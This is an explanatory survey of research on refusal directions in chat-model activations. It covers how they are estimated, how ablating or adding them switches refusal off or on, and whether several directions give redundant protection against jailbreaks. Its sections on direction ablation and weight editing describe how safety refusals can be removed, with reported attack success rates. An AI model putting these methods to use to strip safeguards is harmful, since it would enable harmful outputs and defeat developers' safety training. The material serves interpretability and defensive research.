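# Causal independence of multiple refusal directions, and whether jailbreaks can suppress them all at once

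## What is a refusal direction, and how is it shown to cause refusal?

A chat model is a language model trained further to follow instructions but decline harmful ones, so it will usually refuse to help a user commit fraud. A refusal direction is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way from prompt to answer) that makes the model refuse when added and stops it refusing when removed. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one such direction in each of 13 open chat models, and their paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, is the standard account. Researchers have since asked whether a model can have several refusal directions that work independently, and whether a jailbreak (an input written or optimised to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse) can suppress all of them at once.

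### Directions in the residual stream

Present chat models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds to that vector twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on the result:

y = x + Attention(x and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

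next x = y + MLP(y)

Each block reads the vector and adds its own contribution to it, without overwriting what is there. This running sum is called the residual stream. A Bau Lab course page traces the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Later layers all read the same vector, so a change at one layer can affect everything downstream. *Talking Heads*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper, found that two language models used the stream as a set of channels, in which early layers wrote a feature into a small subspace and later layers read it from there.

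A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of the vector's numbers. An activation's component along that direction is a single number that measures how far the activation extends along it. The linear representation hypothesis, which grew out of regularities in word embeddings, holds that such components track concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model processing a prompt to someone adjusting a great many sliders. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) doubts that the usual formulation of the hypothesis is falsifiable, and argues that a claim of this sort is well defined only for a specific model, a specific place in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Likewise, "the refusal direction" is always shorthand for a direction at some layer of some model, estimated from some set of prompts.

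The usual way to estimate it is the difference in means. Run the model on m harmful prompts h and n harmless prompts b, record the activation x at one layer and one token position, and subtract the averages:

r = (1/m) Σ x(h) − (1/n) Σ x(b)

The subtraction roughly cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common and leaves the average difference between their activations. That difference may not be related to refusal. Harmful prompts also differ from harmless ones in topic, vocabulary and tone, and r will pick up some of those differences. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same method on the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts it did not refuse, which ties the estimate more closely to behaviour. The estimate is still only correlational, and showing that the direction causes refusal requires intervening on it.

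### Addition and ablation

Two interventions do the causal work. Addition puts the direction into the activations for a harmless prompt:

x′ = x + r

Ablation removes the component along the direction from the activations for a harmful prompt. With u = r/‖r‖, the same direction scaled to length 1,

x′ = x − (u · x) u

Suppose a toy model has three numbers per token, and its mean activation is (4, 5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 1, 2) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a harmful prompt has activation (5, 5, 1), its component along u is 0.6×5 + 0.8×5 + 0×1 = 7, so ablation subtracts 7u = (4.2, 5.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 1). The new vector's component along u is 0.6×0.8 − 0.8×0.6 = 0. The third number stays the same because ablation doesn't change anything at right angles to r. Adding r to the harmless mean gives (4, 5, 2), which is the harmful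 mean.

Arditi and colleagues add r at one layer only, the layer it came from, at every token. They ablate at every layer and every token, both before and after the attention block's output has gone in, so that the model can never represent the direction at all. (Ablating at one layer would let the next layer write it back.)

Addition tests whether the direction is *sufficient* for refusal, by checking whether adding it makes the model refuse requests that give it no reason to. Ablation tests whether the direction is *necessary*, by checking whether refusal stops when it is removed. Both tests are needed because a direction can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the model uses a direction to register that it has received an instruction of any kind. Ablating that direction might well end refusals, along with most other sensible behaviour, but adding it would not cause them. Or suppose a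 model has two parallel refusal mechanisms, each able to cause refusal alone. Adding either direction would induce refusal, but ablating only one would change nothing because the other would still cause the model to refuse.

In the parallel case, a search that keeps only directions passing both tests will miss the backup directions that would make refusal robust.

### Counting refusals

Both tests need a way to score answers, and researchers mostly use two rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer a judge rates as harmful. The compliance rate is the share of harmless requests that the model answers rather than refuses. Researchers designed the attack success rate for jailbreaks but also report it for ablation, using harmful requests with no jailbreak. Ablating a necessary direction sharply raises the attack success rate, and adding a sufficient one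 lowers the compliance rate. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, use both rates this way, with a trained classifier to judge harm and keyword matching to detect refusals of harmless requests.

A model can respond to a harmful request with a refusal, a harmful answer, gibberish, or coherent text that is beside the point. A judge that looks for harm counts everything except the harmful answer as a failed attack, so a low attack success rate does not distinguish a refusal from incoherent text. This is a serious problem for ablation experiments, because the rate stays low whether removing a direction leaves refusal intact or wrecks the model's ability to write.

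A judge that looks only for refusal phrases makes the opposite mistake, counting unhelpful answers as successful attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight attacks on three models with several judges. An attack that translates the request into a language with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching, but 2.7% of the time when judged by a language model that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was. They read 50 final responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 neither refused the request nor helped with it, but only translated it back into English.

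Keyword lists also have smaller faults. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), whose main judge is a list of 30 refusal phrases, notes that such a list can miss a refusal in unusual words and can mistake a compliant answer for a refusal if it contains a stock refusal phrase. Compliance rates based on keywords have the same faults. They also don't measure answer quality, so a wrong or garbled answer to a harmless question counts as compliance if it contains none of the listed phrases.

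Both rates also depend on how many times each request is sent. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the same harmful requests 100 times each, using random sampling and no jailbreak, and half of the requests succeeded at least once according to their stricter judge. An experiment that draws one answer per request would have missed most of these successes.

### The evidence from 13 models

Arditi and colleagues studied models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token between the user's instruction and the model's reply. This gave many candidates per model, from which they had to pick one.

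They compared the candidate directions by their effect on separate validation sets of 32 prompts each. To avoid reading whole answers, they scored refusal by the log-odds that the model's next token would be one that typically opens a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They chose the candidate whose ablation lowered this score most on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to raise the average log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts above zero. Ablating it had to leave predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) below 0.1. The direction also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, since one close to the output might only block the words of a refusal.

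The third condition seems to have worked. After ablation, Llama-3 8B still recited a refusal sentence when asked to, so the ablation had not simply made the model unable to produce those words.

The final tests used fresh prompts. Before any intervention, the models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablating the chosen direction reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, while the share that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. At least 14% of the answers after ablation therefore contained no refusal phrase but were still judged safe. Arditi and colleagues report both measures for this reason, and they give examples that one or the other misclassifies, such as a reply that politely corrects a false premise and a reply that opens with a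 refusal and then helps anyway.

Conversely, adding r made models refuse harmless instructions, sometimes with a stated reason. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

How firm is "necessary and sufficient", then? Firm as a general pattern, though weaker in places than the phrase suggests. Llama-3 70B only just met the sufficiency condition during selection, with average log-odds of 0.126 (close to even odds) where Llama-3 8B reached 7.681. The necessity result has a more interesting exception. When the same group made the ablation permanent by editing the models' weights, which is mathematically equivalent, they measured attack success rates on 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set. Much depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message:

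| Model with its direction removed | Attack success rate, default system prompt | Attack success rate, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default system prompt spells out safety rules and Qwen's does not, but giving the Llama-2 prompt to two of the Qwen models hardly changed their attack success rates. So something in Llama-2 kept most answers harmless even without the direction, provided the system prompt called for safety. This may mean that Llama-2 can refuse without using this direction, but an attack success rate alone cannot confirm that, for the reason given above.

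The edited models lost less than one percentage point on average across standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. The worst case was Qwen 7B, which dropped 6.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, all 13 models scored lower, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the kinds of questions models refuse, so some change is expected.

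Part of the drop in TruthfulQA scores came from the difference-in-means direction capturing more than refusal, not from the loss of refusal itself. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) saw the same drop, by 3.0 to 8.3 points, in Llama-3 8B and six newer models. They then found refusal directions by gradient descent, with a penalty for disturbing harmless answers. Ablating those directions instead made the drop 40% smaller on average.

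Subtracting r does more harm than ablation. In the toy model above, a typical harmless activation has a component of 1.4 along u. Ablation moves this component by 1.4, to zero, but subtracting r moves it by 5, to −3.6, a value that ordinary activations never have. Real models show the same pattern. On samples of its own ordinary text, Llama-3 8B's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction.

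### One direction, or the only one?

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as closer to an existence proof than to a study of how best to extract the direction, and they acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They also found it already active on harmful prompts in base models, before any training to refuse, which is consistent with the idea that safety training links refusal to an existing representation. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) later extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal from different token positions, and a model could still register harm while a jailbreak suppressed its refusal.

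Later work supports the intervention results more than the title's claim of a "single" direction. Wollschläger and colleagues report several refusal directions within one model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal and call the single-direction account incomplete. Yet when Coalson and Hong ablated just the difference-in-means direction in four models, attack success rates again rose sharply. These findings are compatible, because removing one direction can disable refusal even if other directions are also involved.

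## When do refusal directions count as causally independent?

The word "independent" covers at least three properties of refusal directions. Two directions may be orthogonal, meaning their dot product is zero. They may be representationally independent, a criterion introduced by Wollschläger and colleagues, meaning that ablating either direction doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations at later layers. Or a set of directions may be redundant, meaning the model still refuses after losing one or more of them. Only redundancy directly concerns whether the model keeps refusing after such a loss, and neither of the other two properties guarantees it.

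### Orthogonality

Orthogonality looks like independence because, as the earlier toy example showed, ablation doesn't change anything at right angles to the direction it removes. In symbols, for r and v of length 1 with r · v = 0:

r · (x − (v · x) v) = r · x − (v · x)(r · v) = r · x

This is exact, but only at the point of ablation. The next attention block and MLP take the altered vector as input, and what they add to it may depend on the removed component.

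Suppose a toy residual stream has three numbers, r and v are its first two axes, and the current state is (2, 1, 10). A later layer reads the component along r and adds it to the v axis, giving (2, 3, 10). To measure how strongly v appears in this state, take the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of (2, 3, 10) with v is 3/√113, or about 0.28. Ablating r before that layer leaves nothing along r for the layer to copy, so the state becomes (0, 1, 10) and its cosine with v is 1/√101, or about 0.10. Removing r therefore reduces the cosine with v by nearly two thirds, even though r and v are at right angles.

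Wollschläger and colleagues tested for this effect in Gemma 2 2B. They used gradient descent to find a second refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. They then ran 128 harmful instructions through the model, with and without ablating one direction, and measured the cosine similarity between the other direction and the activations at the last prompt token in every layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in the later layers, so each partly depended on the other even though they were orthogonal.

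Approximate orthogonality is even weaker evidence, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√d. The residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 5,120 in the 14B version, which gives cosines of about 0.026 and 0.014. A cosine of 0.02 between two refusal directions therefore shows little more than that they are not near-copies of each other.

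Coalson and Hong train models to have several refusal directions. During training, they require the directions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is an exact combination of the others, but not orthogonal. They scale each direction to length 1, subtract the part that lies in the span of the earlier directions, and keep the candidate if the remainder is longer than 0.00001. Two directions less than a thousandth of a degree apart could pass. When they later measure the directions one by one, they do remove each one's overlap with the earlier ones. But the training requirement rules out almost nothing, so their claim that the directions are causally independent has to rest on interventions.

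Another, more basic reason to distrust angles is that nothing in training guarantees orthogonal directions for concepts that can vary independently. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. A word's language and its gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French with male or female. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, since one word can't undergo both.

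To choose its next token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of that token's output vector with the final activation. Training depends only on these scores. For example, a model with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a final activation of (2, 3) produces scores of 2 and 3. A second model could have output vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a final activation of (a, b − a) wherever the first model has (a, b). Its activation here would be (2, 1), which also gives scores of 2 and 3. The two models make identical predictions for every prompt, but the output vectors are 90 degrees apart in the first model and 45 degrees apart in the second.

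Park and colleagues respond by replacing the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product", which corrects for how the output vectors spread through the space. With it, most pairs among 27 concepts in Llama-2 7B were nearly orthogonal. Others dispute how much this shows. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply to this line of work, reports the same orthogonality almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't occur. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites a finding that whitening, the kind of rescaling involved here, can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even when they aren't causally separable.

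The argument also doesn't apply directly to refusal. It covers only the last layer, while refusal directions usually come from the middle of the network. It also concerns distinct concepts, and two refusal directions may represent the same one. But it's still true for refusal that two directions being orthogonal doesn't prove they work independently.

### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define independence by what happens in the model after an ablation. By their Definition 6.1, r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers L if two equations hold at every layer l in L:

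cos(x[l], r) = cos(x₋ᵥ[l], r)

cos(x[l], v) = cos(x₋ᵣ[l], v)

Here x[l] is the activation at layer l in an ordinary run, and x₋ᵥ[l] and x₋ᵣ[l] are the activations at that layer in runs with v and r ablated, respectively. The top equation holds if removing v does not disturb r, and the bottom one holds if removing r does not disturb v.

The ablated run needs its own definition, because the ablation happens again at each layer:

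x₋ᵥ[l] = Aᵥ( x₋ᵥ[l−1] + f[l](x₋ᵥ[l−1]) ), where Aᵥ ablates v

x₋ᵥ[l−1] is the previous layer's activation with v already removed, and f[l] is everything layer l computes from that input and adds to the stream. Aᵥ then removes any v that the layer has written back. Since each layer's input carries the effects of all earlier ablations, the comparison also detects influence that passes through several layers or builds up slowly.

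The toy model fails the bottom equation because ablating r lowers the cosine with v from 0.28 to 0.10. It nearly satisfies the top one. When v is ablated, the later layer still copies r onto the v axis, but the ablation removes the copy, leaving the state at (2, 0, 10). The cosine with r is then 0.196, compared with 0.188 in the ordinary run. The definition needs both equations because influence can run in only one direction, as it does here from r to v.

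The cosine similarity rises slightly, from 0.188 to 0.196, because ablation shortens the vector and cosine similarity divides by the vector's length. The component along r is 2 in both runs, so the rise doesn't reflect any influence of v on r. The equations can therefore hold only approximately in practice. If they had to hold exactly, almost no pair of directions that the model uses would count as independent.

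Wollschläger and colleagues search for independent directions by penalising any difference between the two sides of each equation. They square the difference, average over the layers, and add the result to the quantity that gradient descent minimises. A gap of 0.01 in a cosine becomes 0.0001 when squared, and they multiply the penalty by 200. They apply it to the first 90% of the layers, because applying it too near the output would constrain the model's answers too much.

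Representational independence is stricter than orthogonality, and for directions the model uses, it more or less requires orthogonality. In the toy model, we can replace r with w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is at an acute angle to v. Ablating w from (2, 1, 10) gives (0.8, −0.6, 10), so the component along v drops from 1 to −0.6 before any later layer runs.

The definition covers only ablation, so directions that satisfy it can still interact under addition. For instance, a layer might write to v only when the component along r exceeds 5. If an activation's component along r is 2, ablating r would leave the component along v unchanged, but adding a large multiple of r would change it. The definition also doesn't require the directions to affect refusal. Two directions that the model never uses satisfy it trivially, because their cosines with the activations are about zero with or without ablation.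 Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also require each direction to affect refusal when they add or ablate it.

They also argue that ablating representationally independent directions should manipulate separate mechanisms. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about behaviour, which cosines alone can't confirm.

### Redundancy

Suppose two refusal directions, r and v, are representationally independent, and each adds 3 to a refusal score on a harmful request. The model refuses if the score is high enough.

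| | Refusal needs a score of 5 | Refusal needs a score of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions intact (score 6) | Refuses | Refuses |
| Either direction ablated (score 3) | Complies | Refuses |
| Both directions ablated (score 0) | Complies | Complies |

With a threshold of 5, the model needs both directions to refuse, while with a threshold of 2, either one is enough. Coalson and Hong call a mechanism fail-open if losing one part leads to compliance, and fail-closed if refusal persists after a partial loss. The model in the left-hand column is fail-open and the one in the right-hand column is fail-closed, but r and v are equally independent in both, because ablating one always leaves the other's contribution at 3. The models differ in how later computation combines the two contributions, which Definition 6.1 doesn't measure.

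The distinction matters in Gemma 2 2B, where Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction that was close to representationally independent of the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one barely changed how strongly the other appeared. But when they ablated only the difference-in-means direction, the attack success rate on JailbreakBench rose from 2.5% to 78.6%. The other direction was still present in the activations at about its usual strength but did not stop the model from complying with most requests, so it was not a working backup, though it may still contribute to refusal.

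Two directions can also be redundant without being representationally independent. For example, a model might normally refuse through v alone but have a later layer that writes to r only if v is missing. Ablating v leaves refusal intact because r produces it instead. But ablating v also changes r from absent to strong, which violates Definition 6.1. A search that required representational independence would reject this pair, although the pair makes the model more robust.

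Redundancy also comes in degrees. Suppose three directions each contribute 3 to a refusal score, and the threshold for refusing is 5. Removing any one direction leaves a score of 6, so the model still refuses. Removing any two leaves 3, so it complies. Refusal can therefore survive the loss of any one direction even when no direction can sustain it alone, which makes "each direction can enforce refusal alone" the stronger claim.

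### Which intervention tests which claim

A dot product is enough to check whether two directions are orthogonal. Testing the other claims requires intervening on the model, and what an intervention tests depends on what the researcher measures afterwards.

| Intervention | What to measure | Claim under test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate r, then separately v | Cosine of the other direction with later activations | r and v are representationally independent | Either cosine changes clearly |
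| Ablate r alone | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal survives the loss of r | The model complies |
| Ablate r and v jointly | Refusal of harmful requests, compared with each single ablation | r and v contribute separately | Joint ablation weakens refusal no more than the stronger single ablation |
| Add r | Refusal of harmless requests | r can induce refusal | The model keeps answering |
| Keep r and ablate all the other known refusal directions | Refusal of harmful requests | r can sustain refusal without them | The model complies |

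If a model stops refusing after a single ablation, the cause might be general damage rather than the loss of refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the model isn't guaranteed to be able to process an ablated activation properly, and reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. Restoring the direction is a useful check. Arditi and colleagues ablated the difference-in-means direction and then added it back at a fixed strength, and refusal returned. Ablating a random direction also gives a baseline for how much change to expect from removing an arbitrary direction.

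If refusal instead survives the ablation of r, the result supports redundancy only if r was helping to produce refusal. Ablating a direction unrelated to refusal would also leave refusal intact, so we need separate evidence that r matters, such as a greater loss of refusal when r is ablated along with other directions than when those directions are ablated without it.

*Joint ablation* provides that evidence, but it has to remove the whole subspace that the directions span. Ablating directions one after another doesn't do this unless they are orthogonal. Take r = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) again. Ablating r from (2, 1, 10) gives (0, 1, 10), and then ablating w gives (−0.48, 0.36, 10), which has a component along r once more. Coalson and Hong avoid the problem by first converting the directions into an orthonormal basis, a set of vectors of length 1 that are mutually at right angles and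 span the same subspace. For two directions with basis q₁ and q₂, the ablation is

x′ = x − (q₁ · x) q₁ − (q₂ · x) q₂

In the example this gives (0, 0, 10), with nothing left along r or w.

If ablating either direction alone leaves refusal intact but ablating both ends it, the two directions are redundant. If refusal survives the joint ablation too, something outside the subspace can produce it. If attack success rises steadily with each direction removed, the directions contribute separately but aren't redundant, because redundancy would have preserved refusal after the first removals. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this steady rise when they ablated growing sets of representationally independent directions in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers worked no better than ablating one, which is expected if they were versions of the same direction.

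When ablating one direction already removes most refusals, a second ablation that doesn't raise the attack success rate is harder to interpret. In the toy model with a threshold of 5, ablating r ends refusal, so ablating v as well can't raise the rate, even though v contributes as much to the score as r. The second ablation would still lower the score from 3 to 0. A graded measure, such as the log-odds that the answer opens with a refusal, can therefore detect separate contributions that a count of harmful answers would miss.

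*Addition* is the easiest test to overinterpret because its result depends on the strength used. In the same toy model, adding r to a harmless request at its usual strength of 3 falls short of the threshold, but adding it at double strength causes a refusal. This would show that adding a large amount of r can trigger refusal, but not that r is sufficient at the levels the model normally reaches.

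Two directions can also induce refusal through the same mechanism. In the earlier example, a layer copies r onto the v axis. If refusal depends only on v, adding r induces refusal by raising v. Both directions then pass the addition test, but ablating v disables both. Testing whether r can induce refusal without v requires adding r while ablating v.

Addition and ablation gave different impressions in Coalson and Hong's experiments, which compared their training method with a variant that leaves out joint ablation. Each version yielded ten directions, five of which pushed the compliance rate below 80% when added to harmless prompts, so the two models look fairly similar by that measure. But when Coalson and Hong removed the directions cumulatively, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 97% in the variant and only to 1% in the model trained with joint ablation.

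A direction can also have effects that a refusal rate doesn't measure. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studies two category-specific refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B, partly on requests to disclose the system prompt. Under steering, the model still refused, but it used the wording of its content refusals. The two directions also behaved differently in ablation, sufficiency and injection tests, so each has to be tested separately. Joad and colleagues interpret such interventions more cautiously. They use addition and ablation to test whether their directions are relevant to refusal, and say explicitly that they don't aim to establish causal mediation.

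*Keeping one direction while removing the others* comes closest to testing whether each direction can enforce refusal alone. With two directions, this is the same as a single ablation, since keeping r means ablating v. With three or more, it is a much stricter test. In the example of three directions and a threshold of 5, removing any one direction leaves refusal intact, but removing any two ends it.

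If the model still refuses with only r left, one should ablate r too, as a control, and check that refusal stops. If it doesn't, an unidentified mechanism was producing refusal, and r may have contributed nothing. Coalson and Hong's cumulative test instead removes directions in the order training produced them, and shows at each step whether everything that remains, identified or not, is enough for refusal. It can support a claim of redundancy, but because it doesn't isolate any one direction, it doesn't show that each of the ten could enforce refusal alone.

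## Do ordinarily trained models have several independent refusal directions?

Ordinarily trained chat models have several refusal directions, and some of them barely affect one another. But ablating a single well-chosen direction stops most refusals, so the extra directions give little protection.

### Training a direction instead of measuring it

The difference in means measures a direction from activations, which leaves no way to ask for a second direction or for one with particular properties. Wollschläger and colleagues train the direction itself instead. They keep the model fixed, start with a random direction r, and change it in small steps that lower a number called the loss. Their loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

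L = a · L(ablation) + b · L(addition) + c · L(retain)

The ablation loss is low when the model tends to answer harmful requests with r ablated, and the addition loss is low when it tends to refuse harmless requests with r added at one layer. These two losses turn the tests for necessity and sufficiency into training goals. The retain loss is low when ablating r hardly changes the answers to harmless requests, which rules out directions whose removal damages the model generally.

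When Wollschläger and colleagues varied the balance between the ablation and addition losses on Llama-3 8B, a wide range of mixtures produced directions whose ablation gave attack success rates above 80%. The addition loss alone produced a direction whose ablation gave only about 20%. That direction could cause refusal, but refusal mostly did not depend on it. On Qwen 2.5 3B, moderately increasing the weight of the retain loss reduced the damage to general abilities with little downside, but beyond a certain point the search no longer found directions that disabled refusal.

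Ablating the trained directions works about as well as ablating difference-in-means directions. Across seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama-3 families, the attack success rate on JailbreakBench averages 71.9% for the trained directions and 72.1% for the difference in means. The advantage of training is that the loss can include further requirements, such as independence from a direction already found.

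The search still depends partly on the older method, which was used to generate its target texts. Wollschläger and colleagues produced the harmful answers by ablating the difference-in-means direction and the refusals by adding it, so they train every direction to reproduce behaviour that the difference-in-means direction already produces. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may keep the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

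### Cones of refusal directions

Their first extension looks for a whole region of refusal directions. Take N directions b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another, and mix them with weights that are zero or positive:

r = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_N b_N, with every w ≥ 0

The resulting set is a cone, which is the quarter-plane between the directions when there are two and one octant of three-dimensional space when there are three. Wollschläger and colleagues exclude negative weights because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal. They train the N directions so that the loss is low for both the directions and random mixtures of them.

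To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. But the weakest directions in a cone get much worse as its dimension grows, so the directions in a five-dimensional cone don't necessarily all work well. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions become markedly less effective at five dimensions.

In the Qwen 2.5 family, the drop-off comes sooner in smaller models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have room for more distinct refusal directions because their residual streams are wider. That is plausible, but they compared only four sizes of one family, and width isn't the only thing that changes with size. Inducing refusal was easier than disabling it. Nearly all the directions in the Qwen cones still caused refusal when added, even in cones where ablation had become unreliable.

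An experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests that some requests are more sensitive to one direction in a cone than to another. For each harmful request, Wollschläger and colleagues tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one. For comparison, they ablated one fixed direction and randomly sampled the same number of answers. Varying the direction worked better with few attempts, but the advantage disappeared with many attempts, as random variation between answers mattered more.

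A cone can still arise from a single mechanism. For example, a toy model might have two numbers per token, (4, 4) on harmful requests and (0, 0) on harmless ones, and refuse when their sum is at least 5. Ablating either axis on a harmful request leaves a sum of 4, and ablating any mixture of the two leaves 4 or less, so the model complies. Adding any of these directions at length 5 to a harmless request gives a sum of at least 5, so the model refuses. Every direction in the quarter-plane therefore passes both tests, even though refusal depends only on the sum.

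The toy model also reproduces the drop-off. With N axes and a value of 4 on each, ablating one axis removes only 1/N of the sum, so the directions at the edges of the cone grow weaker as N increases. Wollschläger and colleagues note that the edges of their cones tend to degrade first. This doesn't show that real models use one sum, but it means we can't infer the number of mechanisms from the existence of a cone.

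### Directions that leave one another alone

To look for separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues add the penalty for representational independence, described earlier, as a fourth loss. They train a direction to be independent of the difference in means, then train the next to be independent of both, and continue until they have five. Results vary a lot between runs, so at each step they train five candidates and keep the one whose ablation most reduces refusal on validation prompts.

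Each of the resulting directions disabled refusal much more often than a random direction did, but later directions generally had less effect than earlier ones. The first had an attack success rate of roughly 36% in an experiment that seems to use Gemma 2 2B, where the difference-in-means direction reached 78.6%. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest two explanations for the decline: the search gets harder because each new direction has to satisfy more constraints, or the model may contain only a limited number of independent directions. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

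When they ablated the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B, the steady rise in attack success mentioned earlier overtook the rate for the difference-in-means direction once four were gone, and slowed after that. (Piras and colleagues (2025), whom Coalson and Hong cite, likewise argue that suppressing several directions disables refusal better than suppressing one.)

This result also suggests that refusal depends on these directions in combination, and that they aren't backups for one another. Each of the four directions is independent of the difference-in-means direction, so ablating them should leave that direction at roughly its usual strength. Yet the model complied more often than when the difference-in-means direction itself was ablated, so neither the four directions nor the difference-in-means direction could compensate for the loss of the other. The inference isn't conclusive,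 because Wollschläger and colleagues enforce independence between pairs, and ablating four directions at once might disturb the difference-in-means direction even if ablating each one alone doesn't.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a more unequal set of directions in Llama 3 8B. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, they studied how safety fine-tuning to refuse jailbreaks shifts the model's activations, and separated the shifts into orthogonal directions. A dominant direction governed refusal, while smaller ones represented features such as hypothetical narrative and role-playing, and promoted or suppressed the dominant direction.

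Wollschläger and colleagues cite this as further evidence for multiple independent refusal directions. It supports the existence of multiple directions, but fits poorly with their being independent. If a secondary direction affects refusal by strengthening or weakening the dominant one, then ablating it should change how strongly the dominant direction appears, so the two would not be representationally independent. Secondary directions that work mainly through the dominant one would also be of little use as backups.

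### Eleven directions with one effect

Joad and colleagues studied different kinds of refusal. A model may refuse because the request is harmful, the model lacks a capability such as listening to audio, the question is incomplete, or the user has treated the model as a person. They collected 11 sets of prompts covering such cases and used the difference in means to estimate a refusal direction from each set in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

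The directions are different. In Gemma, estimates from different samples of the same kind of prompt had average cosine similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99, while similarities between kinds ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were similar, but the direction for incomplete requests was almost perpendicular to the one for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that look harmful).

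But adding any of the directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, chosen so that each model initially refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At the strength they report for Gemma, each of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. They conclude that the directions act as a single control that makes the model refuse more prompts, whether harmful or harmless.

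Agreement at this strength is weak evidence, since a model that refuses nearly everything looks the same whichever direction caused it. Tests at lower strengths are more informative. Adding the help-with-crimes direction at a strength of 30 made Gemma refuse 66% of harmless prompts and 98% of harmful ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person had to be added at a strength of 60 to reach the same 66%, and Gemma then refused all the harmful prompts. Four other directions produced similar pairs of rates at a strength of either 30 or 60. So some directions must be added more strongly than others to cause refusal, but they produce roughly the same trade-off between harmful and harmless refusals. However, refusals of harmful prompts were already close to 100% in these tests, which left little room for a difference to appear.

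One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B. Adding it at the strength that worked for the other ten directions left refusal rates almost unchanged, at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for harmless ones.

The wording of the refusals did change between directions. When Joad and colleagues added the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals in a sample of harmful requests cited its limitations as an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, Gemma mostly answered that it did not understand. The wording changed less consistently in the other two models, which mostly refused on safety grounds even with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person.

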